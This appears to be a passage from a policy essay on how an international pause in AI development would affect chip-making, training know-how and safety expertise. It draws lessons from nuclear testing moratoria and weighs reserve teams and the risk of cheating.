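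A pause in AI development wouldn't necessarily stop chip-making. Most leading-edge logic wafers go into phones, PCs and other products, and demand for those would keep most chip-making skills in use. Skills in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are at greater risk because so much of the demand for them comes from AI chips. If an agreement halted AI chip production for years, the packaging and memory lines might be the hardest to restart.

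Training practice is easier to preserve, because most of it takes place on computers. Developers can store the code, the data and a record of every experiment. Meta researchers, for example, published a logbook with their large language model OPT-175B. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures in about two months, and each time somebody had to decide what to do next. Newcomers can learn a lot about such decisions from a logbook, but it won't cover problems that first arise on new chips or with a much larger model.

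What developers forget would depend on the terms of the agreement. If it banned only the largest training runs, they could keep practising on smaller ones. Benkard found that experience with one version of the TriStar only partly carried over to another. If AI is similar, which is again an inference, practice on small models would preserve only some of the skill needed for large ones. An agreement that also banned research, as the MIRI draft treaty would, could make developers forget faster.

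Published methods stay available to everyone, and stored weights preserve whole models, don't decay and are easy to copy. Developers could get worse at building new models during a pause, but they would still have their existing ones. Unless the parties deleted their best models, a cheat could start from the most advanced one and would need to relearn only how to improve it.

AI systems that do research could preserve much of the rest. In the 1990s, MacKenzie called tacit knowledge "a major barrier" to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. It limits today's models less because they learn from examples. They can pick up a skill that nobody has written down as rules if there are enough records of people using it. METR found that these models already speed up development at Anthropic, and a developer that stored one might be able to restart even after most of its engineers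 had left. AI would help less with factory work, where people leave fewer records of what they do.

Forgetting may therefore protect the world least when AI is most capable. Rivals could agree to delete the models that are best at research, but a dishonest one could keep a copy on a few disks. It would then still have the research skill that the honest side had lost, as in the third row of the table.

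### Losing safety expertise

A pause is supposed to let safety researchers' knowledge catch up while other work stops, but that depends on someone continuing to employ them. Many work for companies that fund safety research with income from new models, and a long pause could reduce that income. Some of the people who best understand how models go wrong also train them.

Nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar problem when the United States stopped testing in 1992. Designers lost their most important tool for checking that weapons were safe and reliable. Martz (2014), in *Without Testing*, points out that the country also lost the continual design and production of new weapons, which had kept the designers' skills sharp. Somebody still had to look after the existing weapons. Companies would likewise keep running their existing AI models during a pause, and would need people who could recognise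 dangerous behaviour.

Safety knowledge that exists only in people's heads could fade faster than capabilities stored in code and weights. A restart would then be more dangerous than the original race. Losing safety experts could also undermine the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the numbers used earlier, pacing is worthwhile at a hazard of at least 5% a year if safety advances at half a racing firm's speed. If safety advances at only a quarter of that firm's speed, the hazard must be at least 7.5% a year.

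The parties to an agreement can reduce this risk cheaply by paying for safety research and inspections throughout the pause. Inspectors need to recognize a forbidden training run, so some former developers could move into those jobs. But they would keep part of their skill and could use it in a secret project.

### Refusing a pause or keeping a reserve

A government that expects a long and uncertain restart has a good reason to refuse a pause, even if it trusts its rival today. It can switch its chips back on in an hour, but reassembling a team that has been apart for five years takes longer. If it thinks its rival will forget less, it will worry about the ten-month lead in the table rather than the four-month one.

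The United States faced this problem after it stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium with the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning and set off dozens of explosions in about two months. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The delay was partly political, because President John F. Kennedy hesitated. But in a speech that March, he also said that the country couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories fully alert while waiting for someone else to break an agreement.

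In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. America's military chiefs supported it only with safeguards, which included strong weapons laboratories that could attract good scientists and a readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Designers could keep practising underground, so these safeguards were much easier to meet than they would have been under a complete halt. Weapons laboratories still work hard to pass on their skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons work and a research centre that preserves its records.

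AI rivals could similarly keep *reserve teams*, small groups that stay able to restart development. If both did, neither would need to fear a ten-month lead, so a cautious government would find it easier to agree to a pause. But the pause would also be less safe, because both rivals could restart in 6 months instead of 12, leaving other governments only two months to respond to a breach.

Secret reserve teams would be worse. Suppose that governments expect a restart to take 12 months and need 6 months to respond to a breach. If they detect a breach after 4 months, they can respond with 2 months to spare. But if one side has secretly kept a team together and can restart in 6 months, the response comes 4 months too late. Inspectors would struggle to find such a team, because its members might have ordinary jobs and meet only occasionally. Each side would also suspect the other of having one,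 which would give it a reason to keep its own.

The parties could instead allow declared teams of equal size and let inspectors interview their members. The parties would then know roughly how quickly each side could restart and could set the other limits accordingly. Kennedy's complaint would still apply, since a team that never trains a large model will lose some of its skill, and good researchers may not want to wait for a race to begin. Letting the teams occasionally train a large model under inspection would keep them in practice, but a cheat could exploit the exception.

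A short pause avoids most of these problems. If AI developers forget at the rate Benkard found for aircraft, a year's pause would add only about a month to a six-month restart. At the highest rate estimated for wartime shipyards, the same pause would add a year. Governments could find out which rate is closer by pausing briefly and measuring how long their developers take to return to their previous pace.
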